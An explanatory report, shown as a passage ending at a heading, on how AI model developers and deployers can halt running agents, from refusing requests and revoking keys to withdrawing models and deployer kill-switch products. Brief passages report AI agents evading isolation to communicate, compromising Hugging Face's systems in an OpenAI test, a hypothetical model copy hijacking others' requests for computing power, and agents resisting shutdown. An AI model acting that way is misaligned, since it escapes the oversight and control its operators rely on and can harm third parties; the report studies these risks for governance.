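# AI model developers as the halt layer for agents built on their models

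## How AI agents depend on a model developer, and what the developer can switch off

In a stock market, the exchange can suspend a share, a broker can freeze a client's account, and the clearing house that settles the trades can shut out a member firm. Businesses now hand some of their buying, selling and trading to AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools such as a browser, a payment account or a trading interface. Markets of such agents need an equivalent way to halt trading, but where to put it and who should control it are open questions.

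The company that trained an agent's model is one candidate for the *halt layer*, the level in a chain of firms and systems at which someone can stop agents that are running. Most agents have no AI of their own. They send each step of their work to a model on servers that a model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, controls or licenses, and they wait for the answer before continuing. A developer can therefore stop many unrelated agents at once, in different firms and countries, without access to those firms' computers. A *cutoff* is any act by which a developer stops serving a model to some or all of its users. People disagree about whether a cutoff should be decided by the developer, the businesses that run the agents, or a public authority whose orders the developer carries out. Much of that disagreement depends on what a developer can actually switch off, and for whom.

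A hypothetical home-goods retailer uses sixty AI agents to do its purchasing, forty for kitchenware and twenty for furniture. The retailer is the *deployer*, the business that puts the agents to work. Each agent watches the stock of one product range, asks suppliers for quotes, places orders and schedules payment. On an ordinary morning, the agents have about four hundred orders open with suppliers. Some are awaiting a quote, others have been accepted, and many are on a lorry but not yet paid for. Then one kitchenware agent misreads a supplier's automatic reply as a rejection and orders the same three hundred blenders again every ten minutes.

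### The path of one request

Behind each agent stands an *agent program*, ordinary software that the retailer wrote or bought and that runs on servers the retailer rents. The program does not work out what to buy. It gathers the retailer's instructions, the history of the task, a list of the actions available and the supplier's latest message, names the model it wants, and sends all this to the developer. With it goes an *API key*, the secret code by which the developer's servers recognise a paying customer's requests. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one company's software talks to another's.)

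The servers first check which organisation the key belongs to, whether that account is in good standing and whether it may use the requested model. If the key has been cancelled, they return an error message instead of an answer. Otherwise, if the key is good, the request goes on to the model, usually with automated checks on the text along the way.

The model then returns an instruction to order three hundred blenders from a particular supplier at a particular price. *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for programmers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." It produces a structured request, which either the customer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out. In the retailer's case, the agent program places the order by logging in to the supplier's site with the retailer's password. It then includes the supplier's confirmation in its next request to the developer,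 and the loop starts again.

A single purchase may take a dozen turns of this loop, and the agent cannot continue if the model stops answering its requests. But the developer can withhold only the model's decisions, while the retailer keeps control of the supplier login, the payment account and the order book. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) concludes that even output in which a model resists its own shutdown does nothing until a program executes it, and that this program is conventional software, which conventional measures will stop, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

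### From one refused request to the whole service

A *targeted cutoff* blocks one API key, account, tool or pattern of use, while a *model-wide cutoff* withdraws a model from all its users. There are many options between refusing a single message and shutting down a data centre, and these options differ a good deal in what the developer must know before acting.

The smallest step a developer can take is to refuse one request. OpenAI does this on its models with the strongest hacking abilities, for customers whose traffic it does not retain. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a request that an automated classifier flags as suspicious can return an error, even after the answer has begun to arrive. The refusal takes effect at once and stops only one step of one agent's work. The developer needs to know nothing beyond the text it is processing, and there is little to undo, since the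 customer can send another request straight away. OpenAI's help page explains that a customer whose harmless requests keep failing can write to support with the request's ID, the exact message and a short description of the task. These checks would not stop an agent that keeps ordering three hundred blenders, because the classifier looks for signs of hacking and the ninth order reads much like the first.

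A different OpenAI system comes closer. It monitors agents' traffic for misalignment, meaning roughly conduct at odds with what the people in charge of the agent want, and it can block one conversation from continuing while the customer's other agents carry on. According to OpenAI, the system can do this automatically only when requests come through the company's Responses API and use one of three mechanisms that let it recognise a continuation of the same conversation. If requests through that interface use none of the three, the system still monitors them, and sends alerts if the customer has arranged to receive them, but it can't stop the conversation automatically. Requests through another interface, Chat Completions, fall outside the system, although other safety checks still apply. So when the retailer's programmers chose an interface, probably for convenience, they also settled whether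 OpenAI could halt one runaway buyer without stopping the other fifty-nine.

According to OpenAI's instructions for businesses, the retailer has to set up the alerts itself for each project. Each alert has a field for whether the request was "paused", but OpenAI's technical reference explains that a positive value means only that the block was registered and does not confirm that the response stopped running.

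A developer can slow an account down with less certainty than it would need to refuse service, and can lift the restriction as easily as it imposed it. When OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its policies, it may hold back an answer while it runs more checks, and release it only if they pass. Anthropic's usage policy, as copied on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists throttling, a limit on how fast a customer may send requests, alongside suspension and termination. Throttled agents that buy for a kitchenware department still make their purchases, and the delay does little harm. An agent that trades shares can lose money from a delay of a few seconds.

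Developers can also shut out one user inside a customer's account, provided the customer helps. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a *safety identifier* to each request, a stable code for the individual user behind it. The retailer could give each of its sixty agents a separate code, though OpenAI designed the scheme for human users. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks all future requests under that identifier. This is one of the hardest measures to reverse, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. In cybersecurity cases, OpenAI instead revokes a user's access temporarily, after warnings and a human review, and a customer who wants it restored before a seven-day period ends can contact support. Both measures work only as long as the customer keeps the blocked user from returning under a new code.

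Revoking an API key needs no such help, since every request carries one. Suppose the retailer has issued one key to its forty kitchenware agents and another to its twenty furniture agents. If the first key is revoked, the next request from any kitchenware agent fails, even though only one of them did anything wrong. The furniture agents keep working. A customer in good standing can normally create a new key within minutes, so revocation works well against a stolen key but poorly against a customer determined to continue. This may be why the suspension clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic contracts refer to users, customers and portions of the service, but not to keys.

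Those contracts focus instead on suspending the whole organisation. OpenAI normally sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. In a cybersecurity case, OpenAI may suspend everyone in the organisation over one user's conduct if the customer sends no user identifiers. OpenAI can also act much faster than seven days. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, it may suspend a customer where the law requires it, where the customer has broken the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or where suspension is necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". It promises reasonable efforts to give notice, but may act without notice to the extent reasonably necessary. It also promises reasonable efforts to keep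 an emergency suspension narrow and to restore access promptly once it has verified that the customer has fixed the problem.

Suspension would stop all sixty of the retailer's agents and anything else running on the account, such as a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions. It would also cut off any sister company that uses the account, since affiliates under one contract share a single organisational ID.

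Anthropic gives itself somewhat more freedom to suspend service. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* let it suspend access to "any portion or all" of its services if it reasonably believes that they are at risk or under attack, that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules, or that serving the customer has become illegal. It may also suspend access for two reasons unrelated to an agent's actions: serving the customer would materially raise its costs, or one of its own suppliers has cut it off. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to resume service once the cause is fixed, if it can be. It accepts no liability for what the customer loses in the meantime, so the retailer would bear any losses from empty shelves. Anthropic must give thirty days' notice to end the contract without cause.

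Both companies accept appeals. OpenAI takes them through a link in its warning email, or through its help chat if a user lost access without getting that email. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds across the entire account, and a member of an organisation on hold can press a button to request a review, though the company says replies currently take longer than normal. Appeals seem to succeed rarely. In the second half of 2025, banned users filed 52,000 appeals with Anthropic, and the company reversed 1,700 bans, about one for every thirty appeals. That could mean that most of the bans were right or that the reviewers were hard to persuade. Either way, a purchasing department with four hundred open orders should not plan on a quick reversal.

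These measures all assume that the problem lies with one customer. If it lies instead in a purchasing program that three hundred retailers bought from the same software firm, the developer would want to suspend a *pattern of use* across accounts, and keys and identifiers don't help with that. The developer needs a filter that describes the faulty traffic precisely enough to catch those three hundred retailers without blocking other customers who place similar orders. Such a filter takes time to write and test, but once installed it applies to every customer's next request, and the developer can reverse it by loosening or removing it.

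Developers already run filters of this kind for a few dangerous subjects. According to Perez, when Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, regardless of who sent them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would also require large developers to maintain the ability to suspend an identified use pattern, among other capabilities. However, classifiers can recognise subjects more easily than mistakes. A classifier can tell a question about pathogens from one about blenders, but it would need the retailer's stock records to tell a duplicate order from a large one.

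A developer can also disable a tool without disabling the model. How much this achieves depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. If Anthropic switched off web search for everybody, the retailer's agents would keep placing orders but couldn't look up prices. The tool that places the orders is a client tool, so Anthropic can only stop the model from calling it.

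Agent products and add-ons that run inside the developer's own service are different. OpenAI's terms for outside software makers let it remove any app from its services "at any time for any reason". If a blender supplier offered an ordering app inside ChatGPT, removing the app would affect every shopper who used it and no one else. OpenAI would only need to know that the problem cases all involved the app, and it could restore the app at any time.

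Each request names a model, and the developer can withdraw that model for everyone. Withdrawal does not require telling customers apart, so it is the fallback when the developer cannot do that. The developer does need either some reason to think the fault lies in the model or a government order. Withdrawal can be quick. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on such an order in June 2026, reportedly with ninety minutes to comply, and had restored it worldwide by the start of July. An agent program that requests a withdrawn model gets errors until someone changes the model name, unless its makers have set up *failover*, an automatic switch to another model.

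The only step beyond that is to shut off every model for every customer. This is technically the crudest measure and requires the least knowledge of who is doing what. The companies have also published less about it than about any other measure. Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set out how the companies will handle dangerous capabilities, and found commitments to delay development or withhold a release, but no provision for halting a model already running. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say what evidence would lead to a complete stop, or what conditions would have to be met before service resumed.

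The published measures are most complete for human customers who ask for something forbidden. OpenAI's permanent identifier blocks currently cover suspicious biology and chemistry, and its temporary ones cover hacking. An agent that does an ordinary commercial job badly is a newer problem, and only the misalignment monitoring, of the measures above, is aimed at it. A developer would most likely learn about the blenders when the retailer or the supplier phoned.

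### When someone else runs the model

Many businesses buy access to a model through a cloud company instead of directly from the developer. Google, for example, resells Claude on its Vertex platform. The cloud company receives the requests, checks its own credentials and keeps its own customer records. Under the March 2024 terms for Claude on Vertex (Anthropic, 2024), Anthropic received figures on the volume of use but not the customers' content. With only those figures, a developer could see a surge in use but could not identify the agents behind it, such as a buying agent that keeps ordering blenders. Narrow measures, such as blocking one customer's credentials, are therefore up to the cloud company. The developer can ask the cloud company to act or withdraw the model from the platform.

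Some writers on AI governance welcome the extra firm in the chain. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, treats cloud companies, agent platforms and model marketplaces as intermediaries that could keep records and enforce rules. Proposals for cloud companies to verify their customers' identity, as banks do, first focused on model training, where customers are few and jobs run for a long time. Ansari points out that models in use, by contrast, receive enormous numbers of requests, many of them generated by other software.

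A developer may also license a model to run on a customer's own premises. Requests then don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can't refuse them. Unless the software has to renew a licence code periodically, the developer can only send the customer written notice to stop. For example, Perez describes California's AI Transparency Act as requiring a developer to revoke a customer's licence within ninety-six hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The customer must then stop using the system. If the customer doesn't, the remedy is a lawsuit by a public attorney, which would be a slow way to stop an agent that reorders every ten minutes.

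Anyone may download the files of an *open-weight* model and run them without the developer's further consent, so the developer cannot halt an agent by withdrawing access. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, but Ansari finds that fine-tuning, a round of further training by whoever holds the files, removes controls built into the model. Controls outside the model can survive. Many businesses rent open-weight models from a hosting company, which issues access keys and can revoke them just as OpenAI can. The hosting company is then the halt layer, although it did not build the model and may know little about it. If a business runs the files on its own computers, only that business can halt the agent.

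By Ansari's count, fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have a working technical basis at a major commercial provider. They count as ready only if the business serving the model cooperates and its users have low to medium capability. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a state that runs the model for itself.

### Six places to stop a running agent

The developer's servers are one part of a longer chain. Perez identifies six sites where someone can halt a running agent, who usually controls each one, and how each falls short. Here is how they apply to the retailer's fleet.

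| Site | What a halt there means for the buying agents | Usual controller | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model produces no further instructions | Model developer | The program may still carry out instructions it already has |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The supplier login or payment account stops working | Deployer | The program may retry, or find another tool or route |
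| The agent program's server | The purchasing software shuts down | Deployer or its cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | The machines that run the model stop answering | Model developer | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
| The processors underneath | The chips become unavailable | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not what runs on them |
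| The power supply | The equipment goes dark | Utility or data centre | Logs may be damaged, and effects elsewhere remain |

The developer controls two of the six. The retailer controls the interfaces and shares control of the program's server with its cloud company. The developer can stop this fleet and thousands of others from the model's servers, but it has no control over the supplier login. The retailer can close that login in a minute, but it can stop only its own agents. Neither can recall an order that a supplier has already accepted.

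Who controls each site also depends on how the model is sold. When a cloud company resells it, control of the fourth site may pass to that company. When the retailer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the retailer controls the first four sites, and an outsider who wants the agents stopped can only try to cut off the chips or electricity, or persuade the retailer to stop them.

Perez does not present the six places to intervene as a complete list. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software components, which they had permission to read but not to change. That channel was another place to intervene, as a shared spreadsheet or inbox would be for a fleet of buying agents that used it to pass each other notes.

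## The case for developers as the main point of control

The retailer with the runaway blender agent can close its supplier login in a minute, which is enough when only one retailer is affected. But suppose a recent update to the model makes it misread suppliers' automatic replies everywhere. Hundreds of retailers each find a few duplicate orders, and each probably blames its own software, because only the developer's servers receive requests from all of them.

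People who want developers to be the main point of control argue that most agents run on a few developers' models, so a handful of companies can reach nearly all of them. They add that only the developer can see the same fault or abuse across many customers. They also say the developer can act at once, without a court order or a customer's consent, and can then repair the model, which its customers can't.

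If developers don't stop an agent, often nobody does. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. For agentic systems, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means to stop them rather than a lack of legal authority. Developers already have some of those means, which is a good reason to start with developers.

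### Deployment corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the fullest early version of this view. It sets out what a developer should do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. Most work on catastrophic risk at the time concerned testing before release, but O'Brien, Ee and Williams expected tests to miss some dangers and others to appear later, for instance when users connected a model to new tools. They focused on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but much of what they proposed would also suit ordinary commercial faults.

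A *deployment correction* is a restriction that the developer places on a released model. O'Brien and colleagues grouped these into shutdown and limits on particular users, how often anyone may use the model, its capabilities or features, and what it may be used for. Many of the measures that OpenAI and Anthropic now use fit into these groups. O'Brien and colleagues also listed stronger measures, such as capping the number of applications built on a model, preventing an agent from setting itself new sub-goals, or requiring an independent review before a withdrawn model returns.

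The most useful item for commerce may be the *allowlist*, a list of customers who keep their access when everyone else loses it. A developer could use one to withdraw a faulty model from every shop without shutting down a hospital's ordering system.

Most of the framework concerns preparation. The developer should work out which dangers it might face and what evidence would trigger a response. It should write down who may decide, train those people, and agree with customers on a fallback, which might be an older model, conventional software or human staff. It should also state plainly in its contracts that it may impose restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues left open how to divide the authority to act, but they pointed to Toyota's *andon cord*, which lets any worker on the production line stop it. They also wanted some responses to be automatic, because people would be too slow.

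One of their invented scenarios best shows why it helps that a developer can see across customers. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of a model's answers are unrelated to what users asked. This exceeds a limit of 3% unsatisfactory answers, which automatically suspends access for all but a few essential customers. Staff compare the strange answers, notice that they all concern biology, and conclude that something has tampered with the requests. They finish their analysis by five o'clock. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down without further approval. It later emerges that one copy of the model had been hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power. A customer who saw only their own odd answers would have had little chance of discovering this.

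In another of their scenarios, however, the company learns from investigative journalists that agents running on its model are helping to destabilise a small country's government. A developer can have access to all the traffic and still not recognise what the agents are doing.

O'Brien and colleagues made it a prerequisite that developers "maintain control over model access" and set binding terms for any partner that holds a copy of the model. They called restrictions on openly released models "largely unenforceable".

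They did not want developers to act alone, either. In their plan, the company alerts government agencies during an incident, and cloud companies play a supporting role. They also asked policymakers to consider making preparation compulsory. They expected developers to hesitate, because a company that withdraws its model loses revenue and may lose customers to a less cautious rival. This gives it a reason to set too high a threshold for acting. As one remedy, they suggested a mutual fund, like those of shipowners, to cover part of a company's losses when it had to pull a model.

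The framework's influence is hard to judge. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes deployment corrections in a broader defence plan, but it refers to the 2023 paper as "our report", so it doesn't show that others independently took up the idea. Developers' contracts now permit suspension, much as O'Brien and colleagues advised, and developers' graded measures resemble those listed in the 2023 paper. But that paper's own examples show that companies already had some of these tools. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to have several of these capabilities.

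### What developers can reach and see

The best evidence of model developers' reach is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of thirty prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all of the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the model families of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers give no exact count, and in one place they write only "the majority". The exceptions probably include some of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, since Chinese developers have their own models.

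Some products depend entirely on one developer's models. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build agents for their own workflows, supports only OpenAI's models. It is also one of four products in the index that can act autonomously but have no documented way for the user to stop them. If a Breeze agent went wrong and the business using it couldn't find a way to stop it, HubSpot or OpenAI would have to do so.

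Nine of the thirty products surveyed, all business platforms, let customers choose among models from different developers, so a customer cut off by one developer may be able to switch to another. The survey also left out agents that companies keep for internal use and agents built for a single field, which would include a specialised trading agent. It is therefore better evidence about general-purpose products than about agents used on a trading desk.

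Concentration also has a drawback. Staufer and colleagues warn that an outage, price change or decline in model safety at one developer could affect many products at once. A mistaken cutoff would likewise affect many products.

A developer that can reach an agent can't necessarily see what it is doing. OpenAI runs both the model and the surrounding program for ChatGPT Agent, so it can observe much of the agent's work. When another firm builds the agent, OpenAI receives the requests but may know little about the business behind them. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar gap between the platforms that supply agent-building tools and the businesses that use them, where neither can fully see what the other has contributed.

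Developers can also miss what their own agents are doing. During OpenAI's internal test of its own models in July 2026, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents four days later.

The claim about repair is stronger. The government order against Claude Fable 5 cited a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked that method before restoring the model worldwide. A customer could have stopped using the model but couldn't have made it safe for everyone else. Developers lose this advantage when the fault is outside their systems. Retraining the model won't help, for example, if a retailer's purchasing software sends every order twice.

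### What account bans have stopped

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It puts the number of targets at roughly thirty, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

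The bans ended the group's use of Claude through those accounts. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets, taken data, and apparently handed its continuing access to other teams. Banning the accounts would not have removed that access.

Still, the case supports part of the argument for developers. The group's sustained pattern of activity exposed it, and no single victim could have seen the whole pattern. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to act, and it improved its classifiers afterwards, which may protect organisations that the group never attacked. But it could see only what the group did with Claude. Ten days is also a long time for a campaign that carried out several operations a second at its peak.

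A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose accounts the company had banned. The Iranian operators had invented seven journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that nearly 100 articles appeared or reappeared under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The first article appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month OpenAI published its findings. The bans cut off ChatGPT's help with writing articles and pitching them to editors, but only the outlets could retract the articles already published.

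The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT for tasks that included forging documents. Some of their false claims had already spread widely enough to draw official denials. Much of the centre's published research seems to have come from local employees who didn't know whom they were working for, and those employees could have carried on without ChatGPT. The operators had gained access to ChatGPT even though OpenAI already refused service to users in Russia.

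Banned users also come back. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes bans on accounts linked to a campaign OpenAI had first reported a year earlier. This time the operators had also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) acknowledges that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose which cases to publish, so the accounts can't show how many campaigns went unnoticed. They also concern people who were hiding. A retailer with a faulty purchasing agent, by contrast, has given the developer its real name and a means of payment, and usually wants the fault to stop. A cutoff would probably work much better against that retailer than against a spy, though the developer would be less likely to notice the problem.

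### The comparison with brokers

Financial regulation offers a precedent for putting controls on the firm that provides access. In the United States, trading firms often send orders to an exchange electronically under a broker's name. The Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, requires the broker to check those orders before they reach the market. The broker must block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit, fall outside set limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, it must keep these checks under its own direct and exclusive control rather than leave them to a customer who would rather trade faster.

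Model developers resemble brokers in two ways. A trading firm can't reach the exchange without its broker, and most agents can't take another step without the developer's model. In both cases, the customer may also neglect precautions that mainly benefit other people.

The failure at Knight Capital, a large American broker, shows how little time there can be to react. On 1 August 2012 a fault in its trading software cost the firm $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues cite the case in arguing for automatic responses. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the system sent millions of orders into the market in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it. Its staff also made matters worse by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

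Knight complicates the case for relying on developers, though. The Market Access Rule was already in force, and Knight was the broker responsible for the controls. The SEC fined the firm $12 million, but only after the loss. A duty on the firm that provides access achieves little if the firm lacks those controls and nobody finds out in time. The same would be true of a developer whose faulty update caused the duplicate orders.

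The comparison fails because the two firms receive different information. A broker receives an order in a standard form that states the share, whether to buy or sell, the quantity and the price. It also knows the customer's credit limit, so its software can test the order in a fraction of a second. A developer receives text that includes the model's instruction to buy three hundred blenders, but each customer's software may describe an order in its own way. The text may not include the retailer's budget or what the other fifty-nine agents have bought that morning.

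The retailer's own purchasing software could enforce its spending limits more reliably than the developer could, even if the retailer sent those limits with every request, because that software places the orders. A broker also stands between its customer and the exchange, whereas the retailer's orders reach the supplier without passing through the developer. The payment company and any marketplace the agents buy through are more like brokers, because they handle the transaction and can decline it. A rule modelled on the Market Access Rule would therefore suit them better than the developer, at least for mistakes that show up only in orders and payments.

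## The case for stops held by the businesses and people who run the agents

Besides its spending limits, the retailer knows other things that the developer doesn't. The retailer's staff can see from the stockroom that the blender orders are duplicates. They know which suppliers will cancel an order over the phone and which of the four hundred open orders the shops need by Friday.

The case for making the developer a last resort is that the deployer knows what its agent is supposed to be doing and what a sudden stop would break. The deployer can also close open orders before stopping the agent. It has to answer to its own customers when something goes wrong, so it shouldn't have to depend on the developer to decide when its business stops.

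### What a sudden stop would break

If the developer suspends the retailer's account, the duplicate blender orders stop, and so does all the agents' other work. Suppliers will still deliver the orders they have accepted, but no agent is left to schedule the payments, and quotes expire unanswered. The retailer could instead block one agent from the supplier's site, cancel the blenders that haven't yet left the warehouse, and keep the payments running while a human buyer sorts out the rest.

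A trading agent can do more damage by stopping halfway than by finishing. Suppose it buys a block of shares and stops before selling the futures that would offset the loss if the shares fell. The firm then holds the shares without protection. Its own traders could sell the futures by hand in a minute if they knew about the share purchase.

Perez finds the same problem in chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators stop the process in stages. That comparison supports leaving stops to the people who run the agents. But Perez considers AI agents harder to stop than chemical plants, because several firms share control of an agent and the agent may work against the stop. The retailer can manage its own part of a staged shutdown but not the supplier's or the developer's.

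### How the deployer's role took shape

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) made an early division of roles. It distinguished the model developer from the *system deployer*, who builds and operates the product around the model, and the *user*, who starts a particular agent and gives it a goal. A retailer that writes its own purchasing program is both system deployer and user, while one that buys the program from a software firm is only the user. Shavit and colleagues thought the system deployer would often know more about the agent's field of work than the developer or even the user.

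"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have prevented this by training a more reliable model. Even without a better model, the system deployer could have made the agent ask before buying, the user could have done the purchasing themselves, or the airline could have required a human's consent.

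Shavit and colleagues suggested that system deployers might have to give users a way to shut an agent down gracefully at any time. The user could halt one kind of action, for instance by revoking access to a bank account, or halt the agent entirely. They also wanted agents to prepare for interruption. For example, an agent that has sent two of the five invitations to a meeting would have a script ready to warn those two people that the meeting may not happen. Similarly, the blender agent might keep a list of open orders that goes to a human buyer as soon as the agent stops.

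Shavit and colleagues named two backups for when the user can't or won't stop a harmful agent: the system deployer, and whoever operates the data centre or owns the chips. They didn't list the model developer separately, but under their definitions a company that serves its own model through an API is also one of the system deployers, so OpenAI would usually be included. The list therefore gives less support than it seems to for keeping the developer in reserve.

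In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) drew on agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf, to argue that the usual ways of controlling human agents might not work on AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, lists these methods as incentives, oversight and enforcement. For example, a retailer can't threaten an AI purchasing agent's bonus as it could a careless human buyer's. This makes a working stop more valuable to the retailer, although according to Perez, Kolt also considers enforcement by shutdown weak.

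Kolt also pointed out that it is hard to tell what an AI agent knows. A retailer may know its stockroom well and still not know why the agent keeps ordering blenders. Part of Kolt's remedy is to divide liability among those who design, operate and use agents, which leaves none of them solely in charge.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) described the *oversight layer* a deployer would need. It combines a monitor, which detects when an agent needs outside attention, with an interface through which someone can reject the agent's action or give it more information. A manager could use one to review the agents that employees run. It could also record who approved what, which would help settle responsibility later. A business benefits from an oversight layer even if nobody else has one, whereas agent IDs are useful only once others recognise them.

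Chan and colleagues doubted that AI companies would supply enough of these controls, because a company may hesitate to let customers limit activities that earn it money, such as financial transactions. This gives deployers a reason to get their stops elsewhere, and by late 2026 several software firms were selling them.

### The tools on sale

A deployer can revoke an agent's credentials, block its connection to the model, or shut down the server that runs the agent program.

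Credentials are often *tokens*, temporary digital passes that an agent shows to other software. Okta, which manages logins for businesses, tells administrators to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server, which issues the tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but the ones it holds keep working until they expire or an administrator revokes them. If the blender agent had a token for its supplier with an hour left, it could place up to six more orders, or 1,800 blenders, after the administrator finished all three steps.

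To block the route to the model, a company needs a *gateway*, software that its agents' requests pass through to reach the developer. Salesforce sells one under the name MuleSoft. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, one feature flags suspicious behaviour and another blocks the flagged agent at each *model proxy*, a checkpoint between agents and a model. A person has to review the flag and confirm the block, and can lift the block in seconds.

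CrowdStrike (2026), a security firm with monitoring software on its customers' computers, advertises a switch that terminates a rogue agent where it runs and prevents it from restarting. It says that some of the advertised features may not have been released yet. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the version that went on sale on 3 November only blocked an agent's access to models through a connected gateway. Termination on the customer's own machines was not yet available and had no release date. A deployer can already shut down a rented server through its cloud company, but that also ends everything else running on the server.

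| Product | What the stop cuts off | What stays live | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | The agent's supply of new tokens | Tokens it already holds, until they expire or someone revokes them | An administrator, in three manual steps |
| MuleSoft | One agent's access to models, at each proxy with the feature installed | Proxies without the feature, and logins to other services | A reviewer, who confirms the block |
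| CrowdStrike, at launch | The agent's access to models through a connected gateway | The agent program, and logins to other services | An authorised administrator |

MuleSoft and CrowdStrike thus stop an agent much as a developer does, by cutting it off from its model, and they leave the same gaps. The advantage is that the stop can be more precise. The retailer registered each agent by name in MuleSoft's gateway, so it can block the blender agent without affecting the other fifty-nine. If it blocks the wrong one, it can undo the mistake without an appeal.

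Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a broader MuleSoft product that also lets an operator halt a single request, a session or an entire company account, and block the credentials an agent needs. MuleSoft's instructions for the gateway cover only blocking access to models.

None of these tools cancels an order. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, who called CrowdStrike's switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". The retailer's staff have to cancel the order themselves, and they know whom to call to do it.

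All three products also need a person to trigger the stop. Okta advises customers who want a near-immediate response to set up their own alerts and keep written instructions for a manual stop, because automatic triggers aren't available yet. If nobody at the retailer checked the alerts between ten at night and six in the morning, the blender agent would place about 48 more orders.

OpenAI made pausing the default for its own agents after those in its July test broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the agent unless they identify a false alarm within thirty minutes. A retailer could apply the same rule to orders above a certain value. This would sometimes pause a legitimate bulk order, but the delay would be short if one of the retailer's buyers was available to release it.

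### Independence from the supplier

Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 took the model away from customers who had done nothing wrong. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies to prepare for more such interruptions with a "don't-trust-the-vendor" design. A company's requests would pass through its own proxy, which could switch them to another developer's model or to an open-weight model on the company's servers.

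Gartner also expects clients and insurers to ask whether a company could stop its AI if the supplier failed or the AI went rogue, and it warns that a company with no answer takes on a large liability. Gartner sells advice to the companies it is warning, and it bases its view that further disruption is highly probable on a bill. Still, a supplier waiting for payment will call the retailer rather than OpenAI. EU law also requires deployers of high-risk systems to suspend use in some circumstances.

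Independence has a drawback for everyone else, because a proxy that keeps the retailer's agents running through a mistaken cutoff would also keep them running through a justified one.

### Careless, absent and dishonest deployers

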